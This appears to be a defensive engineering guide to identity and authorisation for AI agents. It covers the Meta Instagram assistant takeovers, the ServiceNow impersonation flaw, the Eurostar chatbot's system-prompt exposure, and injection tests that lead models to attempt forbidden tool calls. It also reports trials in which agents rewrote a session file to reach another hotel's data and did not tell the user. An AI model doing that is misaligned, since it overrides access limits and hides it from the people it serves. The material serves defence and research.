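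The agent had trusted a label that Discord users can edit for themselves. The user ID is much better evidence, because Discord attaches it to an account and the sender can't choose it. *Agents of Chaos* suggests adding the owner's ID to the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. The model would then have the right ID, but it would still have to check it against the sender's, which it did in one channel and not in the other. The program that receives messages from Discord could compare the IDs before the model reads anything.

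### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's AI support assistant was meant to help people who had lost access to a Facebook or Instagram account. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending the assistant to all accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers then used it to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. They named an account and gave an email address of their own that was not registered to it, and the system sent that address the means to reset the password.

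The attacks began around 17 April, according to a notice that Meta filed in Maine (Whittaker, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, 2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites discussion of the flaw on Telegram as early as March, so somebody may have found it before the first recorded takeover. Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May. That weekend, hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They also claimed to have seized short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

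Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the faulty process had produced. On 1 June a spokesman said the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of attacks after that announcement. These could have been new resets or hackers using accounts they had already taken.

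According to Whittaker, Meta notified 20,225 people. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 users in that state. It counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because the real owners may have reset some of the passwords themselves. The count excludes all accounts that two-factor authentication protected.

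Press reports differed on whether the attack worked against accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass this protection. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to make clear that hackers had requested password resets for protected accounts but had not taken them over. Meta said the same in its letter. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the attack also said that it failed against any account with the extra protection. They had no reason to understate what they could do, so their agreement with Meta is good evidence. An attacker who had set a new password still had to pass the second check at login.

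The system wrongly treated control of a new mailbox as evidence of owning an existing account. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that in the hackers' video, the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and that TechCrunch verified that the code arrived in the hacker's mailbox. Returning the code proved only that someone could read the mailbox they had just named, which a stranger can do as easily as the owner. The system also seems to have given weight to a connection from near the owner's usual location, which an attacker can fake.

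### A separate bug or a confused deputy?

Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which did not properly verify that the address matched the one on the account. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* instead describes the assistant as a confused deputy. It had permission to change the recovery address of any account, and used it for whoever was in the chat. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, also criticised the design, which let a chatbot take a user through the entire recovery process in one go.

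Neither Meta nor Stack Overflow claims that the model misunderstood a request, and Willison doubted that the attack counted as prompt injection. Both companies place the missing check in ordinary code. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to add a check that compares the address with the account's existing details before any reset. Stack Overflow would have the code confirm that the requester owns the account. Meta's own description of events also meets Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy, because a stranger with no right to reset a password caused a system with that right to reset it.

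Meta and Stack Overflow disagree about whether the identity check is part of the tool. Meta treats the chatbot as the tool and the check as something separate. Stack Overflow considers an assistant that can perform a privileged action for anyone unsafe unless something verifies the requester first, so it treats the check as part of the design. Fixing the bug is enough if that was the only fault, but if the design was at fault, every other action the assistant can take needs the same examination. In its letter, Meta promises to review similar recovery processes across its platforms, which is closer to Stack Overflow's view than Meta's description of the bug is. The letter doesn't explain whether the check was missing, skipped or wrong, and Stack Overflow's sample of the faulty code is a reconstruction.

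Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, as saying that attackers also talk human support staff into granting access. Stack Overflow is therefore too confident when it argues that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Its argument about monitoring is more persuasive. If Meta's total is roughly right, the attackers took over an average of about 460 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May. A monitor that looked for one privileged action repeating across unrelated accounts might have caught the attacks much sooner.

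### ServiceNow's shared secret

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages through outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so an employee can order equipment or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot must therefore identify both the program that sent a message and the employee who wrote it.

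AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by the security researcher Aaron Costello, describes how ServiceNow failed to properly verify either the outside program or the employee in a set of connections it had added for AI agents. The outside program identified itself with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any organisation where these connections were active. The chatbot accepted an email address as proof of the employee's identity, without a password or second factor. It then linked the conversation to the account with that address and treated everything that followed as coming from that employee.

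A separate secret for each customer would have been safer, but it would still have authenticated only the program. That can be enough if the program has logged the employee in and reliably passes on who they are. Here, anyone who held the secret could claim any employee's identity. ServiceNow should also have required evidence from the employee or from a service that had authenticated them.

AppOmni judged the impersonation fairly harmless by itself. An outsider could send messages to support staff in an administrator's name but would not receive the replies. The risk became much greater because ServiceNow also gave customers of its AI agent application a ready-made agent that could create records in any table. Costello showed that an outsider could use this agent to create an account with full administrator rights.

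The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the same conversation, so the impostor could confirm. A confirmation step can protect a genuine user from an agent's mistake, but not from an impostor. Permission checks didn't help either, because ServiceNow's software applied the permissions of the impersonated administrator, who was allowed to create accounts.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed it for the customers whose systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the powerful agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The flaw became public in January 2026 as vulnerability CVE-2025-12420. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) lists two critical severity scores, 9.3 out of ten from ServiceNow and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database,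 which used an older version of the scoring system.

In the same record, a January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation. Such attacks could be hard to notice, though. Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that conversation logs do not reveal whether someone impersonated the user. A company that read only those logs would see what looked like an administrator asking for a new account. An investigator would need other evidence, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs.

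ServiceNow classified the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent but not the account linking that let the outsider in. The agent's powers determined how much damage an impostor could do. Removing the agent limits that damage but doesn't stop the impersonation, and a new secret works only until somebody obtains it. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring a second factor whenever a customer links an outside identity to an account, and argues that this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. It also warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must perform the second check. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, which is a reason for caution about its claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but the public record supports its basic finding that an outsider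 could act as another user.

### Sender lines and caller numbers

Support agents that answer email and telephone calls often have no equivalent of a Discord user ID to rely on. The sender's software fills in the sender line of an email, so that line can be false, as can the telephone number displayed for a call. Neither identifier shows that the account's owner has logged in.

Some companies' agents still treat an email's sender address or a caller's phone number as proof of identity. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report that some chatbots accepted an email as the customer's own because the customer's address appeared in the sender line. They describe matching a caller's number to the one on the account as among the most common methods of telephone verification and also the least secure. An agent that relies on either check can disclose a customer's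 data to a stranger, or change the account if its tools allow that. De Ceukelaire's research into these and other weaknesses in customer-service agents earned more than $50,000 in rewards in a few weekends.

Mail servers can check whether a domain authorised the server that sent a message, and companies have good reason to use this check against forgery. But a successful check is weaker evidence of identity than a login, because it only concerns the route the message took. A colleague with access to a shared mailbox may have written the message.

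A sender line or caller number can still help an agent find the right record, and the agent can explain a returns policy without knowing who is asking. When a request concerns the account itself, the agent can send the customer to log in on the company's website or app and continue there, using the identity from the session. If the company has to reply by email, its code can take the address from the customer's record and ignore any other address in the message. For phone calls, the company can hang up and call the number on file. If a stranger made the original request, the answer then goes to the real customer instead, who learns that somebody asked.

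### Account recovery without a session

Stack Overflow's proposed fix for Instagram would accept a new recovery address only from a session that already belongs to the account's owner. This is a good rule for a logged-in customer who wants to change an email address, but it can't help someone who is locked out and needs account recovery to get a session back. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, lists ordinary reasons for needing recovery, such as forgetting a password, losing or selling a phone, and losing access to the email address an account depends on.

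Since the person in the chat can't log in, the evidence has to come from something the owner set up earlier, either at registration or in a previous session, such as an email address, a telephone number or a set of backup codes. IDPro gives the example of Reddit, which validated a new user's email address by sending it a one-time link that the user had to open.

1. The requester names an account. The system uses the name only to find a record.
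2. Code reads the email address or telephone number in that record and sends a random code to it. The requester gets the same reply whether or not the account exists, so a stranger can't use the process to find out who has one.
3. The requester returns the code.
4. The server checks that the code is correct, belongs to this account and has not expired. It also limits the number of attempts.
5. If the code passes, the server lets the requester set a new password and sends a notice to the contacts on file.

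The second step is where Instagram's recovery process went wrong. Let c(u) be the contact on file for account u, and let d be the destination of the code. A requester who returns the code has shown control of d. This is evidence of a right to the account only if

d = c(u).

Meta's planned repair lets the requester supply d and then checks whether it matches the account's details. A developer can instead leave d out of the recovery tool's arguments, so that the tool accepts only an account name and the code looks up c(u) itself. Both designs are sound if the code is correct, but the second is safer because it doesn't need a comparison that a developer could forget to write.

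It also stops the model from choosing the destination. An email address in a tool call can be wrong for the same reasons as FailMed's patient number, but a wrong patient number exposes one record, while a wrong destination can give a stranger the whole account and lock out its owner. If the owner has registered both an email address and a telephone number, the user can choose between them, but the tool should accept only the words "email" or "phone" and let code look up the address or number. The agent doesn't need to see either contact in full. If it saw them, it could read them out to a stranger, as the shop agents in the modified tau-bench tasks did with another customer's street.

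A more careful model can't replace checking a returned code. An owner who has lost an old mailbox and a stranger who wants the account may type exactly the same request. Unless something else distinguishes them, the model will help both equally often. The returned code can distinguish them, but ordinary software must check it, because a user can argue with a model about whether to accept a nearly correct or expired code. The model should not see the expected code, since it might reveal it.

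The result of the check must also stay outside the model's control. Suppose a password-reset tool has a `verified` argument that the model sets to true after a successful check. The tool is then trusting a claim again, because the model can write "true" even if no check took place. The server should instead record the success itself, for one account and a short period, and the reset tool should read that record before it does anything. The assistant can still explain the options, start the process and tell a user that a code has expired.

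### When the owner has lost the contact on file

The hardest case is an owner who can no longer open the registered mailbox, because they can't read a code sent there. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost email address among the tasks of Meta's assistant, which may be why the process accepted new addresses. The software should accept a new address only after the requester proves ownership through another method that the owner registered earlier.

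That works only if the owner has a second authentication method. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that services encourage users to keep at least two, which also reduces how often they need account recovery. It requires services to record the date and time a user adds or changes a method. After a suspected takeover, those records can show whether someone added a new method shortly before the owner lost access.

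When an owner has lost every registered method, the service must either accept weaker evidence or refuse recovery. IDPro gives the example of Reddit, which offers no recourse to a user who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes. IDPro also considers checks in the physical world, which are still open to fraud but are much harder to attack on a large scale than a purely online process. A stricter policy lets in fewer impostors but permanently shuts out some genuine owners. The company has to choose its policy in advance, because if it leaves the choice to the assistant, an impostor can try again with a better story.

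One option is to send difficult cases to trained staff. Staff can also be deceived, but they at least give account owners somewhere to go when the automated process fails. 404 Media reports that people who had lost their Instagram accounts found no way to take the problem to a human.

In a practitioner's guide to account recovery, Gupta recommends limiting each account to five attempts an hour, logging every recovery and notifying the owner through previously registered contacts. The limit would have done little for Instagram's users, because a stranger could succeed with a single request. A notice to the old address would have been more useful, especially if the company had also delayed the change long enough for the owner to object. However, a delay also keeps genuine owners waiting.

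Even a correct recovery process proves only that someone controls a mailbox, phone number or device, so a thief who has broken into the owner's email can pass it. Two-factor authentication adds another barrier, as it did on Instagram, unless the recovery process removes it along with the old password. An assistant that can switch off the second factor therefore needs equally strong proof before doing so. Once the server has accepted the wrong person and opened a session, that person passes every ownership check on the account.

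## Taking the user's identity from the session

A customer who chats with a shop's agent has usually logged in already, as FailMed AI's patients had. To use that login, a developer has to pass the customer's identity from the session to the database through a channel that the model can't write to.

### From the login to the query

In a shop whose agent can look up orders, the route has five steps.

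1. The browser sends the customer's message with a cookie or token. The server verifies it and reads the customer's number from its own session record.
2. The server places that number in trusted context, which is data that the runtime passes to a tool directly and that the model can neither write nor alter.
3. The tool's schema declares only what the model has to supply. `get_order` takes an `order_id` and no customer number.
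4. When the model requests the tool, the runtime adds the customer number from trusted context to the model's arguments.
5. The tool's database query filters by that number.

The runtime should also refuse any argument that the schema doesn't declare. Otherwise a model that writes an extra `customer_id` might replace the value from the session.

Suppose customer 17 has logged in and asks for order 2093, which belongs to customer 42. The model puts 2093 in the call, the runtime adds 17, and the tool runs this query:

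```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE id = 2093 AND customer_id = 17;
```

No row meets both conditions, so the query returns nothing and the tool reports that the order was not found. Even if customer 17 claims to be customer 42 and the model acts on the claim, the query still uses 17 as the customer ID.

As in account recovery, the tool should give the same reply whether the record doesn't exist or belongs to another user. *memorywire* (2026), a format for storing agents' memories, follows this rule when someone tries to change a memory. The database command specifies both the memory and its owner, and the error message is the same whichever is wrong.

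### Two repairs for FailMed

Quarkslab published two ways to repair the tool that leaked patient 2's record. One keeps the `patient_id` argument and compares it with the session. In shortened form:

```python
def get_history(patient_id: str):
    own_id = session["user_id"]
    if patient_id != str(own_id):
        return {"error": "Access denied"}
    return fetch_patient(own_id)
```

The other removes the argument from both the function and its schema:

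```python
def get_history():
    return fetch_patient(session["user_id"])
```

Removing the argument is better when the session permits only one value, as it does for FailMed's patients. The reasons are the same as for the destination of a recovery code. The comparison makes sense when the argument has to stay, perhaps because doctors use the same tool to choose between patients, or because another company wrote the tool. It also lets the application log every request for the wrong patient, which could reveal an attack.

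The code above includes a type conversion because FailMed's schema declares the patient's number as text, while the session holds a whole number, and Python treats "1" and 1 as different. Without the conversion, the tool would refuse John his own record. Wrongly treating two different values as the same is more dangerous. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe a defect in their own hotel software, which read permissions from the names of user groups. The software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so groups that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

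### When the session permits several values

For a doctor or a hotel manager, the tool has to check whether the requested record is in a permitted set. Baig and colleagues tested how well such a check works with an agent. Their test user had access to three hotels but was working on a task at one of them. They compared three designs:

- a tool with a `hotel_id` argument, which the server checked against the three permitted hotels;
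- the same tool with a prompt that told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data;
- a tool with no hotel argument, for which the server took the current hotel from the session.

In some trials, the user also asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. With the checked argument, agents requested the other hotel in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned its data all 26 times. The check worked correctly, because the user had access to that hotel. Baig and colleagues count these as leaks because the task concerned only one hotel, though a real manager might well want the comparison.

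The other trials, which used a false system directive in the user's message or an instruction hidden in a guest's record, are stronger evidence of a problem. With the checked argument, these attacks obtained another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials. The rate varied widely by model. Three versions of GPT-5.6 never complied, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 27 of 36 trials. The same attacks failed in all 108 trials with the other two designs.

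The prompt also prevented every leak in the 33 trials of the comparison request, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. Removing the argument gives a firmer guarantee because no call to the tool can name another hotel.

Even so, agents obtained another hotel's data in 12 of the 56 comparison trials without the argument. They did so outside the tool, because they could run commands on the test computer, where an ordinary file recorded the current hotel. In seven trials the agent changed that file, and in five it wrote a new one. None of the agents told the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of the 12 cases and GPT-5.4-mini for the other.

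Trusted context therefore has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. A signed token helps, because any change to its contents invalidates the signature. Baig and colleagues' production server rejected every altered or unsigned token in their tests. But a signature doesn't stop an agent from using somebody else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment picked up session files from neighbouring trials, so an agent that can run commands shouldn't be able to read stored tokens either.

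### When an order number remains

Even after a developer removes the customer number from the tool's arguments, the customer still needs to specify an order. If the tool searches by order number alone, the customer number in trusted context has no effect, and customer 17 can retrieve customer 42's order by giving its number.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found this mistake in a memory service that several groups of agents shared. The service correctly identified each agent, and its rules limited which agents could read another group's memories. But when an agent supplied a memory's number, the service returned the memory even if the rules forbade it. The developers fixed this on 31 May 2026, and a repeat test found no leaks in 36 attempts.

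One way to prevent this is to check the record's ownership after the tool has loaded it. This suits records with complicated permissions, such as a file that its owner has shared with two colleagues. *Securing AI Agents*, a guide from Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of a tool for buying shares. Code takes the user from the session and checks with a permission service whether that user may buy that share. The check has to run before the tool returns or changes anything.

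A query limited to the user's own records, like the one for customer 17, is simpler when each record has one owner. It also works for searches, where the model supplies a product name or a date and there is no record number to check. fissible's demonstration shop does this for both lookups and refunds. In one example, an injected instruction makes the model request a refund on another customer's order. The code searches only the user's own orders, doesn't find that one, and records the refusal without issuing a refund.

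The server can also issue references that work only in the current session. It might list customer 17's three orders under random codes and keep a private table that links each code to an order. The tool accepts only those codes, so it rejects the order number 2093, and a code copied into another customer's session doesn't work there. Baig and colleagues used such codes in some of their trials to avoid sending real reservation numbers to the companies that ran the models. The codes are less convenient for a customer who has an order number from a confirmation email, and the server still needs a filtered query to build the list.

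All three methods prevent the agent from accessing other customers' orders, but it could still cancel the wrong one of customer 17's own orders.

### A second barrier in the database

Developers who have to add the customer filter to every query may forget it in one. Row-level security has the database apply the filter instead. The application sets the customer for each connection, and the database restricts every query on the protected tables to that customer's rows. On a connection for customer 17, a query for all orders returns only that customer's orders.

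PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this feature built in, but MySQL doesn't, so Baig and colleagues built a substitute from views, which are stored queries that an application can read like tables. Each view contained the filter, and the application's account had no permission to read the tables underneath. A query that went straight to a table produced an error instead of every hotel's data. They tested this on a local copy, but their production system still relies on filters in the application's code, and any code that bypasses those filters can read everything.

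The database barrier is particularly useful when a query combines tables. Baig and colleagues describe a query that filters reservations by hotel but then looks up each guest in a separate table without a filter. In their production data, the worst such link led to another hotel's record in 15.72% of rows. Every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

Row-level security depends on the application giving the database the right customer number. If the number comes from the model's arguments and is wrong, the database will return another customer's rows. The same can happen when an application reuses database connections to save time. A connection that last served customer 42 may still have that number set when it handles customer 17's request, so customer 17 would get customer 42's rows even though the query looks correct.

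Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which added a median of 638 milliseconds over their remote link. They now think that resetting the number each time a connection is reused would be better, though a faulty reset would bring the leak back. The number also needs protection if the agent can write its own database queries. SQL Server can lock it for the life of the connection, but in MySQL the application's account can change it at any time.

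### Hidden values in agent frameworks

Developers don't have to build trusted context from scratch, because the main agent frameworks can pass values to tools without showing them to the model. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, an older guide to a popular open-source framework, warns that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk. In current versions, the developer passes a context object when starting the agent, and a tool receives it through a parameter of type `ToolRuntime`:

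```python
@tool
def get_order(order_id: str,
              runtime: ToolRuntime[Context]) -> str:
    """Look up one of the customer's orders."""
    customer = runtime.context.customer_id
    return find_order(order_id, customer)
```

The model sees only `order_id`, because LangChain leaves the `runtime` parameter out of the schema. LangChain's documentation describes the context as immutable and recommends it for user IDs.

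The OpenAI Agents SDK works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Context management*, the developer passes an object to the function that runs the agent, and each tool receives it in a wrapper called `RunContextWrapper`. The SDK doesn't send the object to the model, but tools can modify it. A carelessly written tool could therefore look up a customer by a name the model supplied and store the result in the field that holds the logged-in user, which would let the model choose the identity.

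Google's Agent Development Kit separates arguments, which the model sets, from a Tool Context, which the developer can set. For tools that a developer can't modify, Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* shows a function that runs before each call and blocks it if the user ID in the arguments differs from the one in the session. Quarkslab makes the same comparison inside the tool. Google notes that the method may not work when the arguments don't contain the necessary information. For example, an order number doesn't show who owns the order.

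Google's sample code also shows how easily such a check can fail. In the Python version, if both the session and the call lack a user ID, the two missing values count as equal and the call goes ahead. The Go version refuses the call when the session has no user ID. Google presents the code as hypothetical, but a developer who adapts the Python version should add that refusal.

These features hide a value from the model but don't verify it. If the server copies a user ID from an unverified field in the browser's request, the user can still change it, so the context has to come from the verified session. LangChain's hosting software, Agent Server, can supply the authenticated user to tools. LangChain's *Runtime* includes a sample check that rejects requests without an authenticated user, but the check does nothing when the agent runs elsewhere, so an application on other servers needs its own.

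### Parents, carers and support staff

A filter that allows only the user's own records is too strict for a mother who needs her son's test results. The application can store an approved relationship between the two accounts, so that the session still identifies the mother and code looks up whose records she may open. The agent shouldn't just take her word that she is his mother, and she shouldn't have to log in as him, because the audit log would then show that he had made the request.

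Baig and colleagues give a formula for how far an agent can reach in such cases. Let E(p) be the set of people whose records principal p may open, and let R(t) be the records of person t. If the model chooses the person and code checks the choice, the agent can reach

⋃ R(t), for all t in E(p).

For an ordinary customer, E(p) contains only the customer. For a mother of two, it contains her and both children, so the agent might open the wrong child's record. The application can reduce this risk by having her choose a child on the page before the chat starts. The server checks that the child is in E(p) and stores the choice in trusted context, so the tools can reach only that child's records. To ask about her other child, she changes the selection.

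The relationship may also have limits. A carer might be allowed to book appointments but not read test results, and the permission may end when somebody else takes over, so the tool should check the relationship on every call. The log should record both the carer and the patient.

The same problem is larger when an agent acts for support staff. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on agents in business software, argues that developers should treat an agent as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents. A customer who tricks the agent then gains no extra access. This works well for customers, but a reader of the post pointed out that an agent acting for a bank employee or a human resources department would still have very broad access.

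Auth0 suggests limiting support staff to the customers assigned to them. The application can narrow this further by tying the agent to one support case. When an employee opens a case, the server checks that the customer is assigned to that employee and stores the customer's identity in trusted context. The agent's tools read the identity from that context, so a name in an email or chat message can't switch them to another account. To help another customer, the employee has to open another case. An employee can still open the wrong case, and actions such as large refunds may need separate limits.

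### Several people in one channel

In a group chat, the user may change with every message. The usual format for sending a conversation to a model has only one role for users, so an application with several users puts all their messages under that role and adds each sender's name as text (Yang, Zhu et al., *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model has to work out from this text who is asking and what they are allowed to know. Yang, Zhu et al. tested 26 models on tasks that included guarding confidential data from unauthorised colleagues, and found that privacy violations increased as conversations went on.

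As in the Discord case, the runtime should identify the sender by ID instead of by name. It also needs to track which message each tool call belongs to. If Ana asks for her payslip and Ben posts a message while the agent is still working, a runtime that uses the latest sender will look up Ben's payslip.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and their tools. Users sign their messages with individual keys, and the gateway treats the sender of the latest verified message as the active user. Every tool call must carry that message's identifier, so the gateway can detect a call that belongs to an earlier message. However, the identifier doesn't show whose words influenced the model, so something Ben wrote earlier could still affect what the agent does for Ana.

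The application also needs to check who can read the reply. If the agent fetches Ana's payslip with her permission and posts it in the channel, Ben can read it. The application can send personal results in a private message, or limit the tools in a shared channel to information that every member may see.

### Memory kept between users

Many agents save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. If all users share one store, a note about one customer can turn up in another customer's conversation. *Whose Credential Is It?* tested this with a store of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes the system retrieved included another user's login.

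The agents rarely used these logins. In a harder case, the memory held only one login for an app, a stranger's, and presented it as the user's own. Seven models used it in 80–94% of runs. When the notes named each login's owner but were otherwise the same, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. But when the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, two models used the stranger's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. The owner's name therefore has to come from the authenticated session when the agent saves the note. Even correct names only influence the model's choice. Of the arrangements tested, only a separate store for each user kept other people's logins out of the conversation entirely.

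*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of privacy in systems with several users, found a similar risk for other kinds of information. Agents with both private and shared memory completed more of their tasks. But violations of the rules on who could see what rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy.

Software can also lose an owner's name when it processes the notes. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from conversations and saved them as new notes with no owner. The system treated such notes as shared, so a private appointment that Alice mentioned could become visible to everyone. The developers found the bug before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original note. A safer default would be to let nobody read a note until it has an owner.

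Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* advises developers to isolate agents' memory between users. If users must share a single store, developers can filter the search by owner or check the owner of each note before the model reads it. Either method also blocked leaks between users in experiments reported in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Facts meant for everyone, such as the shop's returns policy, can go in a separate store that customers' conversations can't change.

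### The Eurostar chatbot

A conversation is a record with an owner, so a server that loads one by number needs the same check as a server that loads an order. In December 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners published flaws it had found in the customer chatbot of the international train operator Eurostar. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every new message, along with identifiers for the conversation and each message. The server accepted made-up identifiers. It also checked the signature on only the newest message, so a user could rewrite earlier messages and the model would treat them as genuine.

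The tester, Ross Donald, used altered messages to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, and found that it would display web code in the chat window. Because the identifiers were also unverified, an attacker might have been able to plant harmful content in another customer's chat, but Donald did not test that attack from start to finish. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database. The findings therefore show that a check was missing, but not that anyone read another customer's data. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

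The same mistake would be more serious in an agent that handles orders or medical records. If customer 17 could load customer 42's conversation, the model would receive everything the agent had already told customer 42. No tool would need to run, so the tools' ownership checks would not help.

The server can prevent this by creating the conversation's identifier itself and storing it with the principal from the session. On each request, it checks that the session's principal matches the stored one, and it keeps the earlier messages instead of accepting them from the browser. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can tie the conversation to a random cookie.

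Developers who use hidden context still need this check. In LangChain, `thread_id` selects the conversation's history and is separate from the context that holds the user ID. An application could take the user ID from a verified session but accept the `thread_id` straight from the browser. If the browser sent another customer's `thread_id`, the tools would still fetch the right customer's orders, but the model would receive the other customer's conversation.

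## Checking every call against a policy

Suppose customer 17 has returned an $80 lamp and asks the shop's agent for a refund. The session establishes who the customer is, and an ownership check confirms that order 1047 is theirs. The model still fills in the amount and the card in the call `issue_refund(order_id=1047, amount=80, card="card_17")`. If it writes 800 instead of 80, or uses a card reference it found in an email, the call still passes the ownership check, but the refund is for the wrong amount or goes to the wrong card.

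The session can't supply these values because they depend on what the customer wants, but code can check them before the tool runs. This code, called a policy gate, sits between the model and the tools and allows or refuses each call under rules the model cannot change.

### Which tools, and which calls

Developers often begin by limiting the tools an agent can see. An agent that handles returns might have `get_order` and `issue_refund` but no tool for changing prices. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating. Per-call authorisation is narrower. It decides whether this principal may make this particular call with these values.

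Hiding the price tool helps because the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. But an agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool, and a list of tools can't allow a refund of $80 while blocking one of $800. Checking the call against the schema doesn't help either, because a stranger's card reference fits the schema, just as FailMed's patient 2 did.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three agent frameworks. By default, none of them checked the values in each call against a policy and ran the call only if the policy allowed it.

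- LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the requested tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe a call, but these are not a dependable way to stop it.
- LlamaIndex, another open-source framework, checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. A developer can choose which actions to offer and restrict the key the agent uses. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model wrote.

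To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing a merchant's payout account in a mock payment system and a prepared call that named an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, and the payout account changed.

The claim is only about defaults. All three products leave it to the developer to add a check, and LangChain has a ready-made step for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service, reported no specific vulnerability in the three products and did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may do its own checks. Other frameworks make a similar choice. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* explains that Strands Agents can evaluate rules before every tool call, but only if the developer installs an optional extra.

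### How often models attempt forbidden calls

The missing check matters more if models often request calls they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models that read planted text asking for a forbidden action and presenting it as a necessary step in the user's own task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini attempted it every time. The flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some other flagships had high rates.

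These figures count only attempts, because the test software recorded each call and kept it from having any real effect. A rate of 0.603 might lead to no harm in an application with a sound policy gate, but most of those attempts could succeed in one that runs whatever the model requests.

The wording of the planted text also had a large effect. In a separate comparison, mistral-large attempted the forbidden call in 2.7% of trials when the planted request was crude and in 45.9% when it was tied to the user's task. All the scenarios came from one author and lasted a single turn, so the rates may not carry over to real conversations. Several of the models are also well behind current ones. The gap between the groups is still a warning to companies that test an agent with a flagship model and then switch to a cheaper one.

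### A refund call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own policy gate, ScopeGate, makes its decisions in ordinary code. Suppose the shop gives it a policy for `issue_refund`. A refund may go only to the card that paid for the order, which the shop's code looks up in its payment records. It may not exceed $200. It also needs an idempotency key, a value that identifies one intended refund so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. ScopeGate checks the call for the lamp against these rules in order.

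1. ScopeGate looks for the tool in its policy. It finds `issue_refund` and continues. It would refuse a tool that the policy doesn't list, even one whose name differs by a single letter.
2. It compares each restricted argument with the permitted values. `card_17` is the card that paid, so the call continues. A card reference from an email would fail here.
3. It checks that the amount is a finite number from zero up to the ceiling. A refund of 80 passes and one of 800 fails.
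4. It checks that the runtime has supplied an idempotency key. The key has to come from trusted context, because a model that wrote its own could make a repeated refund look new.
5. It allows the call if every check has passed. If anything goes wrong inside ScopeGate itself, it refuses.

A refund of $150 for the $80 lamp would also pass, because ScopeGate compares the amount with a fixed ceiling, not the order's price. To catch that mistake, the shop needs a rule that looks up what the customer paid and subtracts any earlier refunds.

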